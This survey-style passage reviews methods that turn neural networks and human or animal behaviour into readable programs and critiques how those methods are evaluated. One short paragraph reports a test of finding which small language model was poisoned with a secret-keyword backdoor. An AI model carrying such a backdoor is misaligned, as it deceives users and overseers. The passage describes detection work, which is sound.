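Researchers who have a network's weights can record what each component computes and change it while the network runs. They can therefore test an explanation more strictly than they could with the network's outputs alone, by inferring a program for one component, putting it in the component's place and checking whether the network still behaves as before. If the program covers the entire network, they can compare it with the network directly.

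### What an attention head does

Most of this work concerns transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Components called attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head calculates a set of weights that add up to 1 and mixes information from other tokens in those proportions. In models such as GPT-2, a token can receive information only from itself and earlier tokens. Here are made-up weights for a short sentence:

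| | Lily | lost | her | ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lily | 1 | | | |
| lost | 0.9 | 0.1 | | |
| her | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
| ball | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The row for "her" shows that this token gets most of its information from "Lily". The table is the head's attention matrix, A = softmax(QK<sup>⊤</sup>/√d<sub>k</sub>). Q and K contain numbers calculated from the tokens, QK<sup>⊤</sup> gives a score for every pair of tokens, and dividing by the constant √d<sub>k</sub> keeps the scores from growing too large. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

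A separate part of the head determines what information it copies. A program that reproduces the matrix therefore describes where a head gets its information, but not what the information is or how later layers use it.

### Python programs for attention heads

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write a program for every attention head in four models. For each head, they did the following:

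1. They ran the model on simple stories from a collection called TinyStories and recorded the head's attention matrices.
2. They kept the largest 2.5% of the weights and listed them in a prompt as pairs of tokens.
3. A language model wrote a Python function that takes a sentence and returns a predicted matrix. The function could use standard software for analysing grammar.
4. They scored the function, showed the language model its best and worst predictions and asked for one revision.

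This produced 1,664 programs for about $150, mostly with the model Claude Sonnet 4.

The score is the intersection over union (IoU) of the real matrix A and the predicted matrix Â:

IoU = Σ min(A<sub>ij</sub>, Â<sub>ij</sub>) / Σ max(A<sub>ij</sub>, Â<sub>ij</sub>)

Suppose a program gives "her" a weight of 1 on "Lily" and 0 on the other tokens. Comparing the program's weight with the network's on each token, the smaller values in that row add up to 0.7 and the larger ones to 1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.3, so the row's score is 0.7/1.3, or 54%. Since the weights in a row add up to 1, a program that puts a share m of the weight in the right place scores m/(2 − m).

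With the best program for each head, the mean score was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, which means roughly 82%, 85% and 88% of the weight was in the right place. Programs fitted BERT's heads much less well, perhaps because its tokens also receive information from later tokens.

Hayes and colleagues suggest that scores rise with model size because heads in larger models are more specialised, but the evidence for this trend is shaky. In their appendix, they report lower means of 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama, and describe the matches for Llama-3B as generally moderate compared with those for GPT-2.

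Many of the heads were also easy to describe. In GPT-2, a large share give most of their weight to the first token, whatever it is. The programs scored much better than random or uniform attention, but Hayes and colleagues don't report a comparison with a one-line program that always picks the first token. Without that comparison, the mean scores don't show how much the more elaborate programs add.

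### Programs written for other heads

For each head, Hayes and colleagues tried the program written for it and programs written for other heads, and kept whichever scored highest. This "best program" was usually one written for another head.

| | GPT-2 | TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|
| Number of heads | 144 | 704 |
| Mean score of the head's own program | 46% | 28% |
| Mean score of the best program | 61% | 67% |
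| Heads best fitted by another head's program | 95.8% | 99.9% |

In TinyLlama, the program written for a head was the best fit for that head in only about one of the 704 heads, which is about what assigning the programs at random would give. In GPT-2, it was the best fit for six heads, compared with about one expected by chance.

Hayes and colleagues take this to mean that some programs are general enough to describe many heads. That is plausible for heads that mostly use the first token, since many programs would fit them about equally well. But the result also means the language model rarely worked out what a particular head does from that head's own data. Most of the fit in TinyLlama came from choosing among hundreds of candidate programs.

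Suppose a program links verbs to their subjects and falls back on the first token when a sentence has no clear subject. The fallback could fit an attention head so well that the program is selected for that head, even if the head has nothing to do with verbs. Someone reading the code would then wrongly conclude from the verb rule, which looks like the most informative part of the program, that the head links verbs to their subjects.

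### Replacing heads and deleting them

To test whether the programs could replace the heads, Hayes and colleagues inserted the programs' matrices into the running models, starting with the heads that had the highest scores. They measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

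Replacing a quarter of the attention heads with programs increased perplexity by as little as 16% on average. This was measured on the same kind of stories used to write the programs.

A small increase in perplexity is hard to interpret without knowing how other changes to the same heads would affect it. In one of two comparisons, the researchers gave each head a randomly chosen program from a different category, and perplexity rose by more than 1,000% by the time 5 to 10% of heads had been replaced. So the choice of program matters, although their check that the categories were clearly distinct failed. This comparison is also easy to beat, because a wrong program feeds the wrong information into the rest of the network.

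Deleting a head, by setting its contribution to zero, is a harder baseline for the programs to beat. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, programs did better than deletion at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. Hayes and colleagues think most of the heads replaced up to that point contribute almost nothing. A program can match such a head's matrix nearly perfectly and replace it with little effect on the network, but deleting the head would also have little effect.

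The same problem affects the researchers' broader claim that the programs capture almost the complete function of the heads they replace. They base this on six multiple-choice tests of science and common sense, on which the models did about as well as before with up to 30 or 40% of their heads replaced. But the models scored about as well with heads deleted as with heads replaced until half the heads were gone in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama, so over most of that range these tests can't distinguish a correct program from a deleted head.

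### Programs the network can do without

Even when a head does useful work, a program that replaces it can be hard to test, because another part of the network may do the same work. Suppose two heaters warm a room, and a program replaces one heater's controls. If the room still reaches 20 degrees, the program may be right, or the other heater may be making up for the program's mistakes.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, ran into this problem with a network the size of GPT-2. The task was to close a quotation with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. Somani wrote programs to replace two attention heads that seemed to do this, then retrained the whole network with the programs in place to restore its behaviour. The network then chose the right mark on all 1,280 test prompts, but removing both programs didn't change any of its choices.

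To find out whether the retraining had created this bypass, Somani went back to the network as it was before the programs went in:

| Version of the network | Correct decisions out of 1,280 |
|---|---|
| Both original heads deleted | 1,256 |
| Programs inserted, no retraining | 1,257 |
| Programs inserted, whole network retrained | 1,280 |
| Same network with the programs deleted | 1,280 |

A backup route already got 98% of the prompts right, and retraining extended it to the other 24. Before retraining, the network with the programs was also right on almost all prompts, with 1,257 correct decisions and 23 errors. But all 23 errors were among the 24 prompts that the backup route got wrong, so the network was right on only one of the prompts where the programs could have made a difference.

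If a network behaves the same after a program replaces one of its parts, the program isn't necessarily producing that behaviour, because the rest of the network may be enough. Deleting the program can reveal this, but the test can also mislead. When the program and another part of the network can each produce the behaviour alone, deleting either one changes nothing, even if both were contributing. Measuring the program's contribution then requires disabling the other part.

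The same thing happened in a network with only about 8,000 parameters. After ordinary retraining, the network bypassed the programs when making the decision. When Somani changed the training to make each program necessary, a later head did the work instead. This approach succeeded only after Somani replaced that head with a program too.

### Building a network that a solver can check

For the larger network, Somani then froze every weight except those in the two programs' connections. Deleting the programs now also removed everything training had changed, so training could not create a new bypass. The network again made 1,280 correct decisions with the programs, and it made 1,256 without them.

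Somani next looked for a circuit, a small set of components that can do the task when everything else is set to zero. One of the two programs was unnecessary. The remaining circuit connects the input to an early processing layer, that layer to the other program, and that program to the output. Removing the program from this circuit reduces accuracy to 50%, the same as guessing.

A solver, a piece of software that either proves a statement or finds a counterexample, then checked the circuit. It confirmed that the circuit makes the right choice on all 1,280 prompts, that irrelevant changes to the text don't affect the choice, and that each connection is necessary for some prompts. Testing every prompt would have been enough to check the answers, but the solver also proved a result that covers infinitely many cases. The choice stays the same if every number in the circuit's final internal state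 changes by up to 0.01.

To make the proof possible, Somani gave the network a different attention function and removed its normalisation steps, whose square roots are difficult for a solver. Somani notes that the proof applies only to this rebuilt network and the listed prompts, and a counterexample exists outside the list. The proof doesn't show that the original heads worked like the program. In the full network, the programs still change the decision on only 24 of the 1,280 prompts, because the old backup route remains.

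Somani's attempts to find exact circuits without inserting programs failed. For a similar task with brackets, a circuit that was perfect on the prompts used to find it was right on 247 of 256 new prompts. A later version was right on 255 of another 256. Only a circuit that kept all 144 heads was right on all 512 prompts in the last test. In a separate experiment on quotation marks, a program agreed with a circuit on every example in a dataset, but the solver found a short sequence on which they disagreed.

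### Recurrent networks turned into Python

If a program replaces the whole network, there is no backup route left to do its work. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, did this for small recurrent networks. At each step i, a network of this kind combines the next input x<sub>i</sub> with its hidden state h, which is its only memory:

h<sub>i</sub> = f(h<sub>i−1</sub>, x<sub>i</sub>)  and  y<sub>i</sub> = g(h<sub>i</sub>)

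Their method, MIPS, trains the smallest network it can find that solves a task perfectly. It then records the hidden states and looks for a pattern. In a network that adds two binary numbers, 10,000 recorded hidden states formed four tight clusters. Two bits have four possible combinations, and here they are the digit to output and the digit to carry. MIPS made a table of how the network moves between clusters and searched for the shortest formulas that reproduce it:

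```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d         # digit to output
next_b = b + c + d > 1     # digit to carry
```

The variables c and d are the current digits of the two numbers, b is the carried digit, and ^ gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The program uses the column addition taught in schools, working from right to left. To add 11 and 01 (3 and 1 in binary), it first adds 1 and 1, outputs 0 and carries 1. It then adds the next digits, 1 and 0, to the carried 1, and again outputs 0 and carries 1. Finally, it outputs the carried 1, which gives 100, or 4.

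The evidence is better than a match between outputs, because the program describes how the network's hidden state changes, and any information the network keeps from earlier steps has to be in that state. Michaud and colleagues also used the formal verification tool Dafny to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof does not extend to the network, whose hidden states are only close to the centres of the four clusters.

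Before looking for clusters, MIPS simplifies the weights in ways that don't affect the outputs. Without this step, the code for a network that adds the last five numbers in a list contained constants such as 198, 483 and −187. With it, the code stored the last five numbers and added them. Both programs describe the network correctly, but only the second is readable. Each variable in the readable version is a combination of the network's units, not the value of a single unit.

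MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, all of which its networks had learned perfectly. In early 2024, GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 of the tasks from examples alone, but it failed 13 that MIPS solved. That comparison is now mainly of historical interest, but the reasons MIPS failed still matter. In some networks, noise put a few wrong entries into the table, so no short formula fitted it. Other networks, such as those that found the most frequent number in a list, didn't use separate states and stored information in continuous quantities that a finite table can't represent.

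### Transformers designed for extraction

Transformers are harder to convert into programs because they add the results of many components into the same list of numbers. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a Discrete Transformer, which stores every result as a separate number. Each attention head learns to copy one number from one position, and each small processing unit combines two numbers. Each choice starts as a weighted mixture of options, and training gradually narrows it to one.

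After training, they test whether each head copies from a fixed number of steps back or copies the largest or smallest of the last few values. They record each processing unit's inputs and outputs and use PySR to find a formula relating them. They then work backwards from the output, substituting these descriptions until only the original inputs are left.

One task was to report whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1. The extracted code contained lines such as

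```
V3 = ((V1 - 0.41) * ((V0 - 0.41) * 3.57)) - 0.61
```

which mean little to a reader. Algebra software reduced the complete program to

y<sub>t</sub> = x<sub>t</sub> + x<sub>t−1</sub> − 2x<sub>t</sub>x<sub>t−1</sub>

This gives 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same.

The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole numbers, compared with 21 for MIPS. Their accuracy was 67% on dividing a binary number by 3 and 2% on motion in a magnetic field. They also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, such as a moving average, to which MIPS doesn't apply. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules the formula search couldn't express, so these figures overstate how often the method would work on an arbitrary task.

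A more interesting result is that the same task can lead to different programs. To find the larger of two numbers, the network normally calculated x<sub>t−1</sub> + max(0, x<sub>t</sub> − x<sub>t−1</sub>). When the researchers removed the processing units, an attention head learned to copy the larger number instead. In a task that simulates a spring, networks learned either

y<sub>t</sub> = y<sub>t−1</sub> − y<sub>t−2</sub> + x<sub>t</sub>  or  y<sub>t</sub> = −y<sub>t−3</sub> + x<sub>t</sub> + x<sub>t−1</sub>

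depending on which earlier values they could use. Substituting the first formula for y<sub>t−1</sub> into itself gives the second, so the two programs are behaviourally equivalent, and only the components show which one a network uses.

### Simplifying an ordinary transformer

The Discrete Transformer doesn't help with networks that already exist. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) starts from small transformers of the usual GPT-2 design. It proves that such a network can be rewritten exactly as a program in a version of RASP if its normalisation steps can be replaced with simpler linear ones.

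The exact program is useless to a reader because its size grows exponentially with the number of layers. Huang and colleagues therefore remove every part that hardly affects the output. They also try to replace tables of learned numbers with simple rules, such as "use the previous token". They accept the result if it makes the same predictions as the network on at least 90% of inputs.

The method often produced short programs for networks that also worked on inputs longer than those they were trained on. One program counted tokens to find the most common, and another tracked how many brackets were open. The method didn't find short programs for networks that failed on longer inputs. Huang and colleagues suggest that these networks rely on more tangled mechanisms. If so, the method may find short programs mainly for networks that have learned a general rule, though engineers may worry more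 about the networks that haven't.

The method looks for a program sufficient to reproduce the network's behaviour. A network can have more than one sufficient route, as in the quotation marks example, and pruning may keep only one. The 90% threshold also allows the program to be wrong about up to one input in ten.

### Reading a Breakout network from its weights

Language models can now read some programs directly from weights. Researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of a small game-playing network in a single reply, without running any code. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated this at the Alan Turing Institute, then tried to turn such a network back into code.

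The network has 20,486 weights and plays a miniature version of Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball into a wall of bricks. The researchers gave the weights to Astra and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, along with the game's rules and source code. They let both models analyse the weights with Python but told them not to run the network or simulate the game. Each model wrote a program within about six minutes.

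Both programs produced the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. According to both, two units track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land after bouncing off the walls, and the next layer moves the paddle there. The network ignores the bricks. This matches the design Astra described when it wrote the weights.

The two models also decompiled three weaker networks, which scored 336, 14 and 1, compared with about 503 for Astra's. The resulting programs matched these networks, including their mistakes, in every state tested.

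These networks were easy to read because each of them began as a program. Astra first worked out a strategy and then chose weights to carry it out:

| | Network written by Astra | Network trained by trial and error |
|---|---|---|
| Share of weights that are not zero | 4% | nearly all |
| Median size of those weights | 10 | 0.08 |
| Largest weight | 1,000 | below 9 |

Only 815 weights in Astra's network are nonzero, and only 6 of the 32 units in the first layer do anything. The units that choose the move have weights in the hundreds, so they are always fully on or fully off, and an if-statement can describe each of them exactly. In a trained network, by contrast, a unit's output typically depends on many small contributions.

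Language models were much less successful at interpreting trained networks. Goworek and colleagues trained one to play a version of Whac-A-Mole in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the "do nothing" action. From the weights, Astra identified the game and the positions of all nine holes, but incorrectly inferred that the player catches a mole by stepping on it. A simple heatmap of the first layer shows the positions but not the effect of an action. In another test, Astra had to identify which of two small language models had been poisoned to produce gibberish after a secret keyword. It identified the poisoned model in all ten runs when the poisoning had taken place throughout training, but it never found the keyword.

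The work took three days, and the language models under test wrote most of the code. The ban on running the network was only an instruction, though another AI agent later checked that the models had followed it.

Writing weights also worked much less well when there was no obvious program to start from. Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits were about 50% accurate. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit was 82% accurate, and a trained network of the same size reached 97%. Nobody knows a short set of rules that recognises digits that well, so a trained network that does may not contain a short program to recover.

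## Programs fitted to the behaviour of people and animals

When the black box is a person or an animal, researchers usually have only a record of what the subject saw and did. They have no source code or weights to compare a program with.

### One program for each tower

In their third experiment, Penkov and Ramamoorthy recorded people building towers of cubes in a simulated two-dimensional world. The π-machine found a program for each of the 300 demonstrations. On average this took 67 iterations of 0.4 seconds, or about 27 seconds. A simplified program for a tower of three cubes might look like this:

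```
(pick red)
(place (+ blue [-0.05 1.17]))
(pick green)
(place (+ red [-0.05 1.17]))
```

The colours stand for the current positions of the cubes. The pair of numbers, from the only program that Penkov and Ramamoorthy print, means slightly to the left and 1.17 units up. They interpret this offset as the relation "above", which nobody had given to the π-machine.

The offset records where one builder put a cube. It would be wrong for larger cubes, and the −0.05 may only reflect a slightly careless placement. Each demonstration has its own program, so the 300 programs may contain 300 slightly different versions of "above".

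A list of fixed screen positions would reproduce the same demonstration. For a single placement, it is also the simpler program on the π-machine's scale, where a fixed position is one constant with a complexity of 5, while the sum of a cube's position and an offset has a complexity of 10 + 5 + 1 = 16. The two programs behave differently only if the cubes start somewhere else. The program with the offset would then still build a tower, while the other would put the cubes where the old tower stood. Penkov and Ramamoorthy had 300 recordings they could have used to test this, but they don't report running any program on a demonstration other than the one it was learned from.

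The π-machine found a program for every demonstration, which shows that its language can express these demonstrations and that its search works. This is much weaker evidence of how the builder chose each move. Someone who puts a red cube on a blue one and then a green cube on the red one may be following an order of colours, taking the nearest cube first or following no rule at all, and one demonstration is consistent with all three. Several towers by the same person could distinguish between these explanations, but the π-machine processes one demonstration at a time.

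### Predicting choices one at a time

Psychologists usually fit one program to many people and test it on choices they didn't use for fitting. People don't always do the same thing in the same situation, so the program gives a probability for each possible choice.

A typical experiment is the bandit task, named after slot machines. The subject repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain rewards. A standard model keeps a value for each option:

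```
p_A = 1 / (1 + exp(-2 * (value_A - value_B)))
value_chosen = value_chosen + 0.5 * (reward - value_chosen)
```

The first line makes the option with the higher value more likely. After the choice, the second line moves the chosen option's value halfway towards the reward. Here is the program on four made-up trials:

| Trial | Value of A | Value of B | Probability of A | Choice | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
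| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | A | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.73 | A | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.62 | B | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.38 | B | 0 |

The program gave the subject's four actual choices probabilities of 0.50, 0.73, 0.38 and 0.62. The likelihood is the product of these, about 0.086. Its fourth root, 0.54, is the geometric mean of the four probabilities, which is only a little better than the 0.50 that tossing a coin would score.

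The constants, here 2 and 0.5, differ from person to person. Researchers fit them to some of each person's choices and calculate the likelihood of the rest.

A recurrent network can also predict each choice from the earlier choices and rewards, and it is scored the same way. But it isn't explicitly designed to keep a value for each option, and whatever rule it learns is stored only in its weights. If it predicts better than a handwritten program, the program must be missing something, but it is impossible to tell what from the score alone.

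One response is to make the network very small. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) found that networks with one to four units often outperform classical cognitive models, though a person still has to work out what those units do. *Interpretable abstractions of artificial neural networks predict behavior and neural activity* instead turned a network into formulas, for a task in which people decide how much information to gather. The formulas also predicted people's choices in a separate bandit experiment better than a standard formula for exploration.

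### Letting a language model write the theory

Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, had a language model write the program directly. Their system, CogFunSearch, uses the FunSearch loop and scores programs by likelihood. An outer search looks for one program for a whole dataset, and an inner search fits the program's constants to each subject. On bandit tasks with people, rats and fruit flies, the programs predicted each species' choices better than the best existing cognitive models.

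*Can LLMs be used to discover interpretable models* (2025), a thread about the work, also reports that the programs can generate artificial choices that have the scientifically important patterns found in the real ones. This is a useful extra test because the program has to run on its own choices instead of a real history.

These programs still predicted behaviour less well than neural networks. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026) introduced a successor, DataDIVER, that closed most of the gap. It first searches for the programs that predict best, then shortens them while keeping their scores at or above a set minimum. Across five datasets from people, monkeys, rats and flies, the best programs predicted about as well as recurrent networks on average, though they were 0.9 percentage points worse on the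 human data.

Kasenberg and colleagues found that the best predictors were 12.7 times as complex as the handwritten models, measured by Halstead effort, a formula based on the numbers of operations and variables in the code. The programs with the loosest requirement, which had to keep only half of the improvement in prediction, were simpler than the handwritten models. The researchers could readily understand these short programs, but often couldn't fully understand the ones that had to keep the most improvement.

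The short programs also led to new predictions. In the human task, people press one of four keys and receive between 1 and 100 points. The standard model moves a key's value gradually towards each reward. In the discovered programs, the latest reward can replace the old value, while the values of the other keys drift towards the recent average. Suppose someone presses the same key twice and gets 90 points, then 40. In the standard model, the 90 still makes that key more attractive. In a program that replaces the old value, the key is now worth 40, but the earlier 90 has raised the values of the other keys and so encourages the person to switch.

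Kasenberg and colleagues looked for this pattern in the data and found it. They also confirmed the prediction that a single press of a different key can wipe out the habit of repeating a key. The standard models predict otherwise, so these were real tests, but the researchers ran them on the same dataset they had used to produce the programs. They describe their programs as candidate hypotheses that would have to be tested with new experiments or interventions on the brain.

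*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes AutoCog, a system that runs new experiments. Its language model agents argue for competing theories written as programs, design experiments to distinguish between them, run these on people and write a new theory based on the results. AutoCog found that people's choices show diminishing sensitivity to the value of a cue, and a preregistered study confirmed this with new participants. Because the experiments control what people see, they test the theory under intervention on the inputs, but not on the mental quantities in the program.

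### Programs that read the answer

GeCCo, a 2025 method by Rmus and colleagues, also has a language model write cognitive models, but with a much shorter search. The language model receives a description of the task and proposes three programs in each of ten rounds. GeCCo fits their constants to people's choices and reports a score that guides the next round. The score is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

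BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

where k is the number of constants, n the number of choices and L the likelihood. Lower is better, and each extra constant has to earn its place by improving the fit.

Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, accept that GeCCo and CogFunSearch predict well but argue that this isn't enough. A program can get a good score by using information that the person didn't have. For example, one generated program contained code like this:

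```
value[choice[t]] += bonus
probability[t] = softmax(beta * value)
```

The first line adds a bonus to the value of the option that the person is about to choose, so the program uses the very choice it is supposed to predict. If two options are otherwise equal, beta is 2 and the bonus is 3, the program gives a probability of 99.8% to whichever option the person chose.

Their system, DisCo, uses a FunSearch-style loop with a component called the Validator, which runs four checks:

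- The program must give the same probabilities each time it runs on the same data.
- The probability of a choice must not depend on that choice.
- Changing later choices and rewards must not change earlier predictions.
- The program must not use negative positions in a list. In Python, position −1 is the last item, so code that looks up the "previous" choice on the first trial would read the final one.

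A second component, the Cleaner, deals with constants that have no clear meaning on their own. If two constants only ever appear multiplied together, values of 2 and 3 give the same predictions as 1 and 6, so neither constant alone measures a trait of the person. The Cleaner looks for constants that are strongly correlated or hardly vary between people, and prompts the language model to merge or remove them.

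Kwon and colleagues tested DisCo on three existing datasets. In the planning task, a first choice usually leads to one of two situations but sometimes to the other, and a second choice there may bring a reward. In the learning task, the best of three options changes every 15 trials. In the memory task, people say whether they have seen a word before. DisCo and GeCCo both started from a standard model, used the same language model and wrote 200 programs in each of five runs. These are the average BIC scores for new participants, with constants fitted to the first half of each person's trials and tested on the second:

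| Task | People in the dataset | Standard model | DisCo | GeCCo, valid runs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 548 | 255.2 | 221.3 | 231.7 |
| Learning | 386 | 76.1 | 74.5 | 80.6 |
| Memory | 1,358 | 61.8 | 56.0 | 837.9 |

All of DisCo's final programs passed the checks, compared with three of GeCCo's five in each task. Some of the failed GeCCo programs used the person's responses to predict those same responses, and others calculated the likelihood incorrectly.

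GeCCo's memory score is far worse than guessing, which would score about 69 on 50 yes-or-no answers. Its programs adjusted to each person's recent responses and fitted the first half of the trials too closely. When Kwon and colleagues fitted and scored the programs on the same complete set of trials, the order reversed, with GeCCo at 76.9, the standard model at 83.5 and DisCo at 89.9. GeCCo and DisCo scored almost the same on the other two tasks under this procedure. The choice of trials for fitting and scoring therefore strongly affects the comparison of scores, but not the counts of invalid programs.

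A better score can also be weak evidence of a better theory. When DisCo started the memory task from a model with no theory, its score improved to 52.0. The best program it found has one constant for the difference between old and new words and one for the general tendency to answer yes. The standard model also has two constants, and both models can produce any pair of probabilities for old and new words. The improvement of about ten points must therefore come from something like the permitted ranges of the constants.

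Removing the checks shows how misleading the score can be. When DisCo started the planning task from a simple learning model, it averaged 221 with both checks and 158 without them, and one run without them reached 37. A score of 221 means that the program gave people's choices an average probability of roughly 60%, while 37 means more than 90%, which is hard to believe for such noisy behaviour.

Kwon and colleagues also tested whether the constants were related to anything outside the task. In all five runs from the stronger standard model, the constant for planning ahead was lower in older people (correlations of −0.19 to −0.23) and higher in people with higher IQ (0.12 to 0.19). They credit the Validator with keeping such associations stable. But the same two associations also appear in their full results in all five runs with both components switched off, so their stability is weak evidence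 for the checks.

The Validator also can't check whether a program makes sense. One of DisCo's programs for the planning task uses the same two numbers both as the values of the two second-stage choices and as the values of the two situations in which people make those choices. This mix-up doesn't break any of the four rules, and every run that, like this one, started without a theory scored better than the standard models.

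### Wrong answers as edited programs

*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) moved from simple choices to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The researchers studied wrong answers because correct ones reveal little about how someone reached them.

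The method starts with a program for the correct rule. A language model is given the puzzle, the program and one wrong answer, and replaces a few lines of the program to try to make it produce that answer. Software then removes any lines that no longer affect the result, runs the program and keeps it if the output matches the wrong answer. Up to two squares may differ, except in the smallest grids. The model makes 15 attempts for each wrong answer, five each with limits of two, four and eight edited lines.

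In one puzzle, the solver should colour the least common shape red and all the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer matches a program that colours the rightmost shape red. This rule fits the first two examples but not the third, which was on screen for the people who gave this answer.

LeGris and colleagues collected 7,402 wrong attempts by 1,387 people, excluding apparent mouse slips and plain copies of a grid. The edited programs reproduced 49.1% of them. On the half of the puzzles with human-written programs, they reproduced 52.5%, compared with 25.8% for a search through more than 16 million single-line edits. However, reproducing an answer doesn't identify the rule behind it, and half of the reproduced answers had two or more matching programs.

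On the same half of the puzzles, the programs for wrong answers were 19.1% shorter than the correct ones. The method can't make a program longer, so LeGris and colleagues ran it again with the correct answer as the target. Those programs were 5.2% shorter, which leaves 13.9 points that the method's bias toward shorter programs doesn't explain. People may also follow rules more complicated than the correct one, but this method would mostly miss them.

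LeGris and colleagues suggest that people settle for a rule that is good enough, which psychologists call satisficing. In 20.9% of the reproduced attempts, the program works on some of the examples but not all, which fits this suggestion. More of these programs work on the first examples than on the last, as expected if people stop checking early, but this may instead be because puzzle designers put the easier examples first.

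But for more than three quarters of the reproduced attempts, the program didn't work on any example. Someone who inferred a rule from the examples should normally be able to reproduce at least one of them. These people may have found a better rule and misapplied it to the last grid, or the program may have matched their answer for some other reason.

The researchers then applied the method to two openly available language models. They ran one of them at three levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much text the model writes before answering. For comparison, people solve 59.9% of these puzzles on the first attempt.

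| Model | Puzzles solved | Wrong answers reproduced | Extra shortening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 51.5% | 11.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 54.4% | 18.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 59.3% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 62.8% | 29.3% |

The last column compares programs for wrong answers with programs for correct ones on 56 puzzles that people and all the models sometimes got wrong. Models that solved fewer puzzles had simpler programs for their wrong answers, and reducing a model's effort also made these programs simpler. Like people, the models often followed rules that fitted only some of the examples. The most common error for both people and models was basing a decision on the wrong feature, such as a shape's position instead of how common it is. This accounted for 45% of reproduced human errors and between 43% and 64% of the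 models' errors.

Part of this similarity could come from the method, because language models from one family edited the programs and sorted the errors for both groups. When LeGris and colleagues tested the method on 148 artificial errors of known types, it reproduced 147 of the grids but named the right type of error for only 76%. Different programs could produce the same grid, and some corresponded to a different type of error.

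People and models also tended to fail on different puzzles. The correlation between their success rates was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 among the models. Programs for the models' errors more often added arithmetic, such as doubling a number, while programs for human errors more often left out a single step of drawing or colouring. Given one human error and one model error on the same puzzle, a classifier that only counted changes in the functions used could distinguish them 65 to 69% of the time.

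## Whether readers understand the programs

Penkov and Ramamoorthy were the only people who read the programs they found. According to Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, researchers commonly present a few programs and claim that they are interpretable without having anyone else read them. Notation alone doesn't make a program readable, so to find out whether people understand a program, researchers have to give them the program and a task.

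### One rule written three ways

Suppose a search returns this Python program for a heater:

```
def heat(target, room, window_open):
    if window_open:
        return 0
    gap = target - room
    return min(3, max(0, 0.5 * gap))
```

The heater gives no heat while the window is open. Otherwise it supplies half the gap between the target and the room temperature, but never less than 0 or more than 3 units. The same rule with arbitrary names looks like this:

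```
def f(a, b, c):
    if c:
        return 0
    d = a - b
    return min(3, max(0, 0.5 * d))
```

And here it is folded into one dense expression:

```
f=lambda a,b,c:(not c)*min(3,max(0,(a-b)/2))
```

The three programs are behaviourally equivalent. There are several ways to measure how well a reader understands them:

- **Predicting the output.** If the target is 20, the room is at 12 and the window is closed, the answer is 3. Anyone who knows Python can work this out from all three versions, though the one-line version requires knowing that Python treats `not c` as 1 or 0 in a multiplication.
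- **Finding an error.** Suppose the search had reversed the window condition. The line `if not window_open` followed by `return 0` looks wrong immediately, because it heats the room only when the window is open. With arbitrary names, `if not c` looks no stranger than `if c`.
- **Editing the code for a purpose.** Raising the maximum to 5 units means changing one number in any version. To allow a little heat while the window is open, the reader first has to find out which variable stands for the window.

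A good score on one of these tests doesn't guarantee a good score on the others. Someone can calculate every output of the version with arbitrary names without knowing that it controls a heater.

Meaningful names help only if they are correct. If the detector behind `window_open` responds to the curtains, a reader will confidently misunderstand the program, whereas the name `c` would have made them check what the detector responds to.

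### People who edited programs

In 2021 a small experiment tested editing. Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, presented LEAPS, the system that writes programs in the robot language Karel. They chose three tasks that LEAPS had not fully solved and asked three people to improve its programs. The participants could program but didn't know Karel or the tasks. They had 30 minutes per program, including the time needed to learn the language. They could first change up to five statements, and then tried again with up to three. The average returns, where 1 means that the task is complete, were:

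| Task | Original program | Up to 3 edits | Up to 5 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top off markers | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Mark four corners | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Harvest | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

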